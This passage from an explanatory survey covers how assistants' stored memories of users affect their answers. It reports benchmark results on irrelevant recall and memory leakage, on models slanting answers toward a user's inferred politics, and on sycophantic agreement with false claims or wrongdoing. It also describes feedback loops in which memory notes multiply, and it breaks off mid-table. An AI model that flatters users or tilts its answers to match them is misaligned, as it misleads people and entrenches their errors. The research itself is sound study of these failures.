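Measuring this sameness requires a fair baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, but it compared those answers with answers to unrelated questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of the similarity came from answering the same prompt, although some remained after they allowed for this. Any two weekend plans will have something in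 common, so it is more useful to compare the plans for Ruth and Omar with those they would have made for themselves.

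## Memories used where they do not belong

Users can usually notice when an assistant brings up a memory for no good reason, though they can't easily notice a missing option. Over-personalization is the use of stored information where it doesn't help or does harm. One form is irrelevant recall, where an answer includes a stored fact that the question doesn't call for, such as Ruth's cycling when she asks how inflation works. Cross-domain leakage is irrelevant recall from a different part of the user's life. For example, Ruth might ask for help with an email to her landlord about a broken boiler and get a draft that mentions her mother's stay in hospital.

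Repetition occurs when the same memory keeps appearing in answers to different questions. Ruth may not mind a reference to cycling when she asks about birthday presents, but she may be tired of it if it also appears when she asks about novels and back pain.

Recommenders seldom have these problems because their whole task is personal. Whenever Ruth opens the events app, it has to predict what she would like, so her history is relevant, although the app may misread it or rely on it too heavily. An assistant gets both personal questions and impersonal ones, such as how to remove a wine stain, in the same text box and has to tell them apart.

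### OP-Bench: 1,700 tempting questions

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested how well assistants make this distinction. It started with LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations spread over many sessions, and treated one speaker in each as the user and the other as the assistant. Language models then wrote questions for 20 users.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
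| Unrelated to the user's interests | 318 | A keen cook asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS |
| Baiting, or only seemingly related | 100 | A basketball player asks how a friend can recover from a pulled muscle |
| Repetition | 882 | Someone interested in productivity asks several questions about working from home |
| Sycophancy | 400 | An electric-car engineer asks a question that wrongly assumes the cars never cause emissions |

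The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and three sizes of Qwen3. Each model answered without memory, with plain retrieval of past passages, and with each of three more elaborate systems (Mem0, MemU and MemOS) that extract, summarize or organize what the user has said. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's scores out of 100, where a higher score means less over-personalization.

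| Set-up | Unrelated questions | Baiting questions | Repetition | Fall in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.9 | 99.6 | 71.9 | – |
| Plain retrieval | 77.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 32.7% |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 56.0 | 44.3% |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 | 51.3% |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 54.7 | 49.6% |

Memory lowered the overall score of all six models, by 26.2% to 61.1%. Those figures are not quite comparable, because the published averages don't combine the categories in the same way for every model. If irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy are given equal weight for every model, the falls are about 32% to 54%. With either method, plain retrieval lowered each model's score the least.

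Better recall does not fully explain why the elaborate systems scored worse. On LoCoMo's recall test, GPT-4o-mini scored 78 out of 100 with MemOS, 49 with plain retrieval and 6 with Mem0. Mem0 did worse than plain retrieval both at recalling facts and at leaving them out where they do not belong, although a score of 6 may reflect a problem with how the researchers set it up.

These results don't show how often assistants over-personalize in ordinary use. Reviewers compared an answer with memory and one without, and kept a question only if they judged the answer with memory inappropriate. The prompt also told the model to act as the user's friend and, when relevant, to use memories to make the reply "personalized and engaging". A model without memory has no stored hobbies to mention, so it was almost certain to score near-perfectly on unrelated questions.

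### Why irrelevant memories get into answers

One cause is that memory systems almost always return something. In OP-Bench, they retrieved memories even when a question was completely unrelated, though most of those memories were not very similar to it. A system that always takes the closest few matches will return something for a question about HTTPS, even if the user has only talked about cooking.

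Requiring a minimum similarity would remove many of these matches, but it would not solve the problem of baiting questions, because the memories MemU retrieved for those had an average similarity of around 80%. For example, a basketball player's training history resembles a question about a pulled muscle, even though the question is about someone else's injury.

The second cause is how models use the memories they receive. As a language model produces each word, it assigns each word in its input a numerical weight, called attention. After adjusting for length, Hu and colleagues found that memories received more than twice as much attention as the question. This fits the idea that memories distract the model, but a high weight doesn't prove that a memory caused a particular remark. The more detailed attention analyses used only Qwen3-8B, the smallest model in the study.

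Asking the model to filter the memories before answering helped in some set-ups. When GPT-4o-mini was given worked examples of filtering, its score on unrelated questions rose from 48 to 89 with Mem0 but fell slightly with plain retrieval. The methods that reduced over-personalization most also tended to make the model worse at recalling facts about the user when it needed them.

### Repetition or consistency?

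Hu and colleagues measure repetition with a score, S, adapted from Ziegler's intra-list similarity. S is the mean pairwise distance used for recommendation lists (1 minus the average cosine), computed on embeddings of answers instead of on books. Ziegler's readers saw the books together as alternatives, but the answers respond to different questions, which a real user might ask weeks apart.

Some similarity between such answers is desirable. If Ruth asks for a packed lunch, a dinner-party menu and a restaurant, all three answers should fit her diet. In the simplified model used earlier for stock phrases, three unrelated answers have cosines of 0 and an S of 1. Adding the same component to all three raises every cosine to 0.5 and lowers S to 0.5. The score is the same whether that component is meat-free food or the phrase "as a keen cyclist". If the assistant forgot her diet in one answer,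 S would improve to 0.83.

The score therefore can't distinguish tedious repetition from proper consistency. The human review doesn't solve this, because reviewers saw one question at a time and repetition is only visible across several answers.

Memory made the answers more alike. The six models scored between 62 and 72 on repetition without memory and between 38 and 63 with it, where lower scores mean more repetition. Plain retrieval was the mildest system overall, but it produced the most repetitive answers from the two smaller Qwen models.

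A better test would record which memories each answer used and check whether the question needed them. Using Ruth's diet would pass in all three answers about food, but using her cycling in an answer about novels would fail. The test could also distinguish using a fact from mentioning it, since an assistant can give Ruth a good vegetarian menu without first reminding her that she is vegetarian.

### PersistBench: searching for failures

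*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested 18 models on 500 items. Each item is a question with 4 to 16 memories, all of which go into the model's input. Two hundred items test whether memories from another part of the user's life leak into the answer, and another 200 test whether stored beliefs make the model agree with the user too readily. The remaining 100 are a control, with questions that the model can answer well only by using a memory.

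The control matters because a model could avoid leakage by ignoring memory altogether. The table shows the percentage of items each model failed.

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 88.0 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5 | 82.0 | 55.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100 | 4.0 |
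| Grok 4 | 86.0 | 100 | 5.0 |
| **Median of all 18** | **53.0** | **97.8** | **16.5** |

GPT-4o and Llama rarely leaked irrelevant memories into their responses, but they failed to make full use of helpful memories more than half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked about as rarely as Llama and almost always used the helpful memories, so a model can keep irrelevant memories out and still use helpful ones.

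The test penalizes the use of "cross-domain" memories, but the term is slightly misleading. The judging instructions, which *Memadapter* (2026) reproduces, treat a memory as belonging to the question's domain if it is necessary or materially useful. If Ruth asked for a new hobby, her injured knee would count as relevant even though it is a medical matter.

The researchers searched for items that cause failures, so the median failure rates don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a few memories and a question, three models answered, and another model scored how badly the memories had affected the answers. The search then produced variations, mostly of the memory-question pairs that had caused the worst failures. The researchers checked the top pairs on three more models, added harmless memories for realism, and had people review every item.

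The scoring rule also raises the failure rates. Each model answered every leakage and sycophancy item three times and failed the item if any answer was bad. A model that leaked in 20% of its answers to every item would fail about 49% of the items (1 − 0.8³). A model that failed 53% of items could therefore have leaked in as few as 22% of its answers. That share would be higher if its failures were concentrated in certain items.

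Another control gives a better idea of how much the failure rates depend on the search. When Pulipaka and colleagues shuffled the memories between items, failure rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of their original level. Shuffling is closer to the situation where a user asks about something new, although the questions still came from the same search.

Stricter retrieval didn't solve the problem. Raising the minimum cosine similarity from 0 to 0.6 reduced average leakage from 50% to 0%, but increased the failure rate on the control questions from 20% to 97%. Having a language model choose the memories was a better compromise, reducing leakage from 50% to 31% while increasing failures on the control questions from 19% to 27%.

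### Sorting memories by subject

Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tried a milder change. They kept all the memories in the model's input but grouped them under headings instead of presenting them as one list. In one version, a language model sorted them into 11 fixed categories, such as health, employment and finance. In a second, it could also add new categories, such as family. A third version divided each category into subcategories.

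They tested seven models on PersistBench, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2.

| Arrangement | Average change in leakage, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fixed categories | −5.7 |
| Fixed categories plus new ones | −8.8 |
| Categories with subcategories | −4.2 |

The flexible version reduced leakage in all seven models, with the largest drop in DeepSeek V3.2, from 69% to 55%. It also reduced failures on the control questions from 23.3% to 20.7%. Average leakage with an ordinary list was 56.2%, so the headings prevented roughly one leakage failure in six.

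Headings help most when a memory clearly belongs in one place. Ruth's vegetarianism could go under health, identity or food, and any of these could be the wrong heading for her next question. PersistBench items also contain at most 16 memories, while someone who has used an assistant for years may have hundreds. The headings barely reduced sycophancy, from 96.5% to about 95%. A stored belief about investing can be under the right heading and still bias an answer about investments.

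### Deciding whether a preference applies

Even a memory on the right subject may not suit the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to fall asleep to. In the paper's test, RPEval, a model must decide whether to ignore a preference, use it to supplement general suggestions, or let it dominate the answer.

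People correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%, even though they were prompted to consider whether each preference applied. Random guessing among the three choices would have scored 33%. When the models wrote answers, they seldom overlooked a relevant preference. More often, they limited the answer to the preference when general suggestions would also have suited the user. This is preference narrowing, which Feng and colleagues call a "filter bubble".

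Feng and colleagues say that more capable models did worse at ignoring preferences. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.1, but the smallest model scored lowest of all, and four models are too few to establish a trend.

Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, has the model predict how the user would have worded the request for each possible intention, then check which prediction is closest to the actual request. For example, someone who wanted energetic music would probably not have asked for help falling asleep. The method corrected about 80% of a set of known failures from a large commercial assistant.

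Newer models can often recognize that a preference doesn't apply but use it anyway. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) tested Ministral 3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 on RPEval and on *BenchPreS* (2026), which covers formal writing. An assistant should leave jokes out of a letter to the tax office, for example, even if Ruth likes them. On BenchPreS, Gemma 4 rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences when asked only whether each one applied, but when asked to write the text, it used them so heavily that a judge scored the leakage 9.4 out of 10.

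Jang and colleagues found that telling a model it would have to write an answer next made it more likely to decide that a preference applied. Telling it to output a fixed sentence had no such effect. Making the decision in a separate step and giving the model the result before it wrote reduced Gemma 4's leakage score to 1.1 on formal writing. On RPEval's plainly stated preferences, the score fell only from 8.3 to 5.2.

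*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested more powerful models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Each of its 1,227 pairs places the same preference and request in two situations, and the preference should affect the answer in only one. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The user has plenty of credit in the first situation, but only enough for coffee from an urn in the second.

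| Model | Chose suitable replies from a list in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both situations | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

These models were also better at recognizing a suitable reply than at writing one. A relevance filter would not have helped, because the preference is on the right topic in both situations. A classifier given only the preference and the request predicted that the preference should be used in both situations for 99.4% of pairs.

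Some of the failures are debatable. In the second coffee situation, Claude Opus 5 advised the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. The test counts this as wrong, but someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might well agree with the advice. Lu and colleagues excluded pairs in which an answer covered both possibilities, such as one choice for going alone and another for going with company, though this may be the most useful kind of answer when the assistant is unsure.

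### Whether users mind

Most of these tests rely on people or language models to judge what an invented user would want, and their verdicts can depend on what they know about that user. *UXBench Pro* (2026) compared answers written with and without a user profile. An evaluator that couldn't see the profile preferred the answer written without it 62.5% of the time, compared with 54.8% when the evaluator could see it. Some references to a user's life may seem irrelevant only because the judge doesn't know the user.

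*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) avoided this problem by asking people about their own memories. Its 821 usable judgments came from 87 ChatGPT users, who compared answers to questions they had previously asked. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with the person's memories and one without.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without memory | No preference |
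|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

With the middle instruction, people preferred Claude's answers with memory by 48% to 37%, but preferred Gemini's answers without memory by 60% to 31%. How a model uses memories therefore seems to matter as much as whether it has them.

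The researchers selected the 15 of each person's 100 questions for which memory changed the answer most, so these figures exaggerate how often users would notice a difference. The preferences were also fairly unstable. When ten people repeated their comparisons three days later, they chose the same side 68% of the time.

Automatic judges chose answers with memory substantially more often than users did, even though the judges could see the same memories. A developer who relied on such judges to improve an assistant could make it bring up the past more often than its users want.

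## Agreement and slant inside a single answer

An assistant can use a memory without mentioning it, and the only sign may be that the answer favours the user's view. Suppose Ruth asks whether the council should build cycle lanes on the high street. The assistant gives three reasons for the lanes and three against, so topic entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two sides. But the reasons in favour come first and cite figures, while each objection begins "some drivers complain that" and ends with a rebuttal. The answer ends by calling the lanes a sensible investment.

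List measures miss this slant because they count the reasons or compare them with one another, while the slant comes from the order, the wording and the conclusion. An answer for a keen driver could give the same six reasons with the emphasis reversed and get almost the same diversity score.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user more than the facts or fair judgment support. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. Agreement sycophancy protects the user's positive self-image, for example by telling Ruth she was right to miss her sister's wedding for a bike race. Perspective sycophancy mirrors the user's viewpoint, as the cycle-lane answer does, even if the model never says the user is right. Both definitions require the mirroring to be excessive, and whether it is excessive depends on the request. If Ruth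 wants arguments to use at a council meeting, a one-sided answer is what she asked for.

### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain and colleagues asked 38 students at American colleges to ask a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask an assistant. The students averaged 90 queries each over two weeks. The researchers then gave these histories to several models and compared their answers with those the models gave without context.

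The agreement test used ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum's members had decided that the poster had behaved badly. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
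|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini would therefore side with the user in roughly three-quarters of its answers. This figure is approximate because the regression estimates the change for users who were neither men nor liberals. Gender and politics had no significant effect, but 38 people are too few to rule out an effect.

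In three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize, which may explain some of the difference. Some of the effect of chat history also had nothing to do with the user. Unrelated conversations of the same length raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT-4.1 Mini.

ChatGPT had rewritten the forum posts as more general situations that any of the students might have faced, so the forum's verdicts may not fit the rewritten versions perfectly. Some of the answers counted as sycophantic may have been fair. This affects the rates without context more than the changes between conditions, since every condition used the same ten conflicts.

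To test slant, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explain one possible government policy on each of ten political topics, with and without a student's chat history. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their views, from 1 to 4. They gave the two versions different ratings in 48% of pairs, but chat history did not make the explanations significantly closer to their views on average.

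Slant increased only when the model could infer the student's politics. The students judged GPT-4.1 Mini's guess about their views reasonably accurate in 71% of cases and Claude's in 45%. When the guess was very accurate, Claude's explanations were about 0.4 points closer to the student's views than when it made no guess, and GPT-4.1 Mini's were 0.24 points closer.

The students who had revealed their politics may have differed from the others in ways that affected their ratings. Closeness to a user's views is also an imperfect measure of slant, because a moderate might give a balanced explanation the top rating. And the researchers tested slant only with chat histories, so the result doesn't show whether a memory profile would have a larger effect on slant, as it did on agreement.

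### Leading questions

People can get one-sided answers from an assistant with no memory by asking one-sided questions. Leung and Urminsky (2025) examined this in 21 studies with 9,906 people, reported in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs about six topics, including caffeine and nuclear energy, and then wrote a search term for each. Between 9% and 34% of the terms were one-sided, depending on the topic. The terms tended to lean towards what the writer already believed, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24).

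Among 713 other people who chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% said they had worded their search to confirm a belief, so people can ask leading questions while sincerely looking for information.

Leung and Urminsky then showed 774 people an answer from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". The answers acknowledged the other side. For example, the one about the health benefits of caffeine warned of insomnia and a fast heartbeat. Even so, people who read opposite answers ended up about half a standard deviation apart in their beliefs about nuclear energy, petrol prices and crime rates.

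This experiment probably exaggerates the everyday effect, because the researchers chose the queries and made them all one-sided. In another study, people wrote their own Google searches about caffeine. The direction of the search term explained only about 7% of the link between their beliefs before and after searching (0.045 out of a coefficient of 0.64). The rest must have had other causes, such as what people already knew.

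Broader answers can counteract a leading question. In a study by Leung and Urminsky, 793 people wrote a question for a chatbot about how age affects mental abilities. One chatbot was instructed to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and another to cover several perspectives in about the same number of words. People who got the broad answer ended with a more positive view of ageing (an average rating of 3.98, against 3.40) and found their answer about as useful and relevant as the others found theirs. Leung and Urminsky interpret this as more updating of beliefs. The broad answers did lead people to different beliefs, but the study doesn't show that those beliefs were more accurate.

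Conversation itself may encourage leading questions. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 people research one of three political topics, such as universal health care. Each person used web search, a GPT-4 chatbot, or a version of the chatbot that linked to its sources, all drawing on the same balanced set of articles. For each person, the researchers subtracted the percentage of queries that went against the person's existing view from the percentage that supported it. The difference averaged 1.5 percentage points for web search, 15.0 for the chatbot and 16.2 for the chatbot with links.

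Afterwards, the chatbot users also favoured an article on their own side over an opposing one more strongly than the web searchers did. But their stated opinions had not moved further, and their essays were no more one-sided.

In a second experiment, with 223 people, Sharma and colleagues had some chatbots favour the user's view and others oppose it. The difference in queries was 42.9 points with a chatbot that agreed, 12.3 with one that disagreed and 15.6 with a neutral one. This suggests a loop in which a slanted answer prompts another slanted question. The comparison with the neutral chatbot is weaker because that group came from the first experiment. People also seemed slow to notice a bias in their favour, since those whose chatbot agreed with them did not rate it as significantly more biased than people rated the neutral one.

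### What memory adds

An assistant with memory can give a slanted answer even to a neutral question. Ruth can avoid asking "Why are cycle lanes good for towns?", but careful wording won't help if the assistant has already guessed her view from her profile.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the effect of a profile from that of a stated opinion. They had 13 models comment on 450 short news items about American policy. In one condition, the model also received a description of the user as a member of a political group, such as "Committed Conservatives", but not the user's opinion. Three models, two of which were among the 13, scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

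All 13 models moved towards the views they associated with the group. The difference between the effects of right-wing and left-wing profiles ranged from 4.0 points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 15.8 for Kimi K2.5. When users stated an opinion but had no profile, Kimi moved away from their view, while Llama 3.3 70B, which had reacted little to profiles, moved towards it more than any other model. Susceptibility to profiles and susceptibility to stated opinions had a rank correlation of −0.76 across models. A developer who tested only stated opinions could therefore approve a model that, once it has a memory, shifts strongly towards the views it associates with a user's group.

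The lean that came from a profile was also harder to see. The judges looked for specific faults in each comment:

| Fault | No information about the user | Profile only | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores trade-offs | 18% | 30% | 38% |
| Leaves out one side's facts | 9% | 20% | 28% |

The prompt asked for an opinion and told the model not to mention the user's social category. That instruction may have hidden the profile's influence. The profiles also stated the user's politics outright, whereas Claude's memory omits politics by default, and a note that someone cycles is a much weaker clue to their politics.

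In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to count only unwarranted agreement. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement, each containing a claim they had already classified, for example as false or disputed. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the supposed sender raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

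A profile of someone else made little difference to how often the models wrongly agreed with the user, and a long stretch of unrelated maths and science lowered the rate by 1.5 points. The information about the user therefore seems to have mattered more than the extra text. Without a profile, the models wrongly agreed with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% from those who seemed open to it, a difference of 20.2 points, which is nearly three times the average effect of a profile.

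How a system stores information about the user also affects sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems on conversations in which users had expressed misconceptions. The models were more sycophantic with a memory system than with the plain chat history, and the step that extracts memories from the chats substantially increased sycophancy. This fits the large effect that Jain and colleagues found for short profiles.

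*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) also found that personal details made models more open to the user's opinion in debates. This happened in 70.4% of comparisons on average, where 50% would mean no effect. Neutral text had no significant effect on the one model tested with it.

Pulipaka and colleagues, who searched for failures, found far higher rates. In PRISK, reversing a stored preference almost always reversed the side the assistant took. The 7-point average probably better reflects what memory adds when the user is already pressing for agreement. It may be too low for neutral questions, where a profile could be the only clue to what the user wants to hear.

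### Do satisfaction ratings train models to agree?

Developers often ask people to choose the better of two answers, then train a model to produce answers like the chosen ones. If people choose agreement for its own sake, this training will make the model more sycophantic. If they also return more often to an assistant that agrees with them, developers have little commercial reason to make the assistant less sycophantic.

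The best evidence that people reward agreement comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o that either affirmed or disapproved of the participants' actions.

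| Outcome | Affirming version compared with disapproving version |
|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 10% lower |

Participants often called the affirming version "objective" or "fair". If people can't tell that an answer is sycophantic, they can't adjust their ratings for it.

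In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues explain that their experiment had no neutral version because people often took neutral answers as approval. They compared the supportive version with one instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may simply have preferred support to condemnation, and might have liked a tactful, honest answer just as much. The researchers also couldn't know who had been at fault in these conflicts, so some of the people who became more certain that they were right may have been right.

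Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta looked for the same preference in three datasets of human choices between answers.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the two answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference is weak and occurs mostly where agreement is appropriate. If they are right, this undermines the simple version of the incentive argument.

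Their own breakdown fits that conclusion poorly for Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on answers. Among the categories they list, voters there favored agreement most for invalid claims about morals and relationships, the situations that Cheng and colleagues studied. For these claims, the chosen answer was the more agreeable one 23.4 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. The same figure was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to represent diverse values. Who rates the answers, and what they are asked to judge, therefore seems to matter a great deal.

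A weak preference could still have a large effect if training amplifies it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge in place of human raters, but did not train a model on the human choices. Another model generated the judge's instructions for values such as supportiveness. The instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

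The researchers picked 20 values likely to make models wrongly agree with users. After training, models rewarded for these values wrongly agreed 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models rewarded for the opposite values. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. A developer can therefore train a model to be more sycophantic without human ratings, though the effect here was small.

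The differences between models are the strongest argument against the claim that commercial pressure makes sycophancy inevitable. GPT-5.1 did not become significantly more agreeable when given a memory profile, and Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed, although both come from companies that want users to return. Leung and Urminsky's result also suggests that people will accept a broader answer, at least on a subject like ageing, though they may be less willing to accept one about their own behaviour in a quarrel.

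### Measuring the lean

One way to detect slant is to ask the same question with two opposite profiles and compare the stances of the answers:

D = s(q, A) − s(q, B)

Here s(q, A) is the average stance of several answers to question q with profile A, and s(q, B) is the average with profile B. Suppose −10 is strongly against the cycle lanes and +10 is strongly for them. If the answers average +4 for a cyclist and −2 for a driver, D is 6. A no-memory baseline shows how far each profile moved the answers. If the baseline is +3, the cyclist's profile moved them up 1 point and the driver's moved them down 5.

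A D of 0 doesn't guarantee fairness, because an assistant that strongly favours the lanes no matter who asks would also score 0. A large D isn't always a fault either, because the cyclist and the driver should get different answers to "Would the lanes help me?"

The scores also depend on the judges. In the study by Fu and colleagues, the judges' scores correlated at 0.91 or higher for comments written without information about the user, but at only 0.38 to 0.76 for the shifts caused by a profile and an opinion together. On a sample of 100 such comments, the judges' average score correlated at 0.63 with people's ratings. This level of agreement may be good enough to compare models over hundreds of questions, but not to decide whether one answer to Ruth was slanted.

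A simpler measure is the share of an answer's reasons that oppose the user's view. It needs no second profile, but it gives the cycle-lane answer a perfect 0.5. Counting words instead of reasons would help if the objections were shorter than the supporting reasons, but not if the assistant spent as many words dismissing the objections. Developers could also raise the score by adding weak objections.

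Aiming for equal shares can cause false balance, where two sides appear equally well supported although the evidence favours one. Leung and Urminsky give the example of Barack Obama's birthplace, where a broader search may expose people to more misinformation. An answer that gave half its space to the false rumours would score 0.5 and mislead the reader. For a question like this, the right share depends on the evidence, and D should be 0 because the facts are the same for everyone.

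Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid false balance by classifying the user's claim first and then checking whether the answer challenged it when it should have. Their automatic grader matched human judgments on 92% of 299 examples and 93% of another 99. But a model that disputed everything would show no unwarranted agreement, so researchers also need to count unwarranted challenges. Someone must also decide which claims count as settled, which is hardest for the political questions where slant matters most. The method also works only when the user makes a claim. Ruth's question about the cycle lanes doesn't contain one, so only a comparison with the answers given for other profiles, or for no profile, could show that her cycling had tilted the answer.

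## How old claims multiply in memory

A slanted answer can outlast its conversation if the assistant stores a summary of it. Suppose that after the answer about cycle lanes, Ruth's assistant wrote "User supports cycle lanes on the high street", though she had never said so. The note can then multiply:

1. The system stores the claim in its memory of her.
2. Weeks later, Ruth asks who is standing for the council, and the system retrieves the note because it resembles her question.
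3. The assistant uses the note and begins its answer with the candidates who favour the lanes.
4. The system summarizes this chat as "User wants a candidate who supports cycle lanes" and stores that too.

When Ruth next asks about the town centre, the system may retrieve both notes and write a third. It then has three records of her opinion, all based on one guess. She may not know that any of them exist, since ChatGPT initiated nearly all the entries that Dash and colleagues studied. A claim that was true at first, such as a note that she is training for a race in June, can multiply in the same way. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that one bad entry can affect many later steps, because stored text shapes the system's answers, which shape what it stores next.

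Copies do the most harm if the model treats them as separate pieces of evidence. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested this with news reports instead of memories. They showed four models false claims about invented people, so the models had little else to go on. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently.

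An assistant's summaries also reword the same claim, so the Gemini result may apply to them. Adding a note that the reworded reports were all versions of one story reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate to 36%, but did not reduce the two smaller models' rates. However, Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, so several of an assistant's notes about one user may mislead it less than reports from several newspapers.

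### The recommender's loop and the assistant's

A recommender that learns from clicks on its own suggestions has a similar loop. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) found that such loops made users' behaviour more alike with each cycle. But when Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated online shopping with Amazon data in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, each shopper's purchases became more varied, while purchases as a whole became concentrated on a few popular items.

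The loop in Ruth's events app continues only when she makes a booking for it to record. The app's suggestions influenced her choice, but the booking still shows that she was willing to go. The assistant, however, can write a new note from its own answer even if Ruth ignored that answer, so the number of records can grow without any new evidence about her.

In a recommender's feedback loop, one user's clicks also change what similar users see, whereas Ruth's notes affect only her own answers. She can also correct an assistant in one sentence, while YouTube's sidebar needed about 30 videos to adjust to a change in viewing. Whether that sentence is enough depends on how many copies of the old claim remain.

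### Measuring the echo

Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, define memory echo as the extra exposure that old information gains through repeated processing, without new independent evidence. They tested 190 questions on four memory systems: A-MEM, Mem0, CoM and LangMem. For each question, they planted an old answer and created three histories. In the first, the system stored the answer once. In the second, it also retrieved the answer six times. In the third, it also wrote a new record repeating the answer after each retrieval.

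The researchers then added the same verified correction to all three histories, ran 30 more queries without writing anything to memory, and finally had a model answer the question.

Their main measure, echo density, is the old claim's share of the retrieved records:

ED = Σ w(r) · b(r) · s(r) / Σ w(r), over all ranks r

The weight w(r) is the rank discount from earlier, 1/log₂(r + 1). The term b(r) is 1 if the record at rank r descends from the old claim and 0 otherwise, and s(r) is the record's cosine similarity to that claim, with negative values set to 0.

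Suppose Ruth tells her assistant that she opposes the lanes because they would remove her mother's bus stop. She then asks about the council, and the system retrieves five records.

| Rank | Record | Weight | Similarity to old claim | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supports cycle lanes | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Wants a candidate who supports them | 0.63 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
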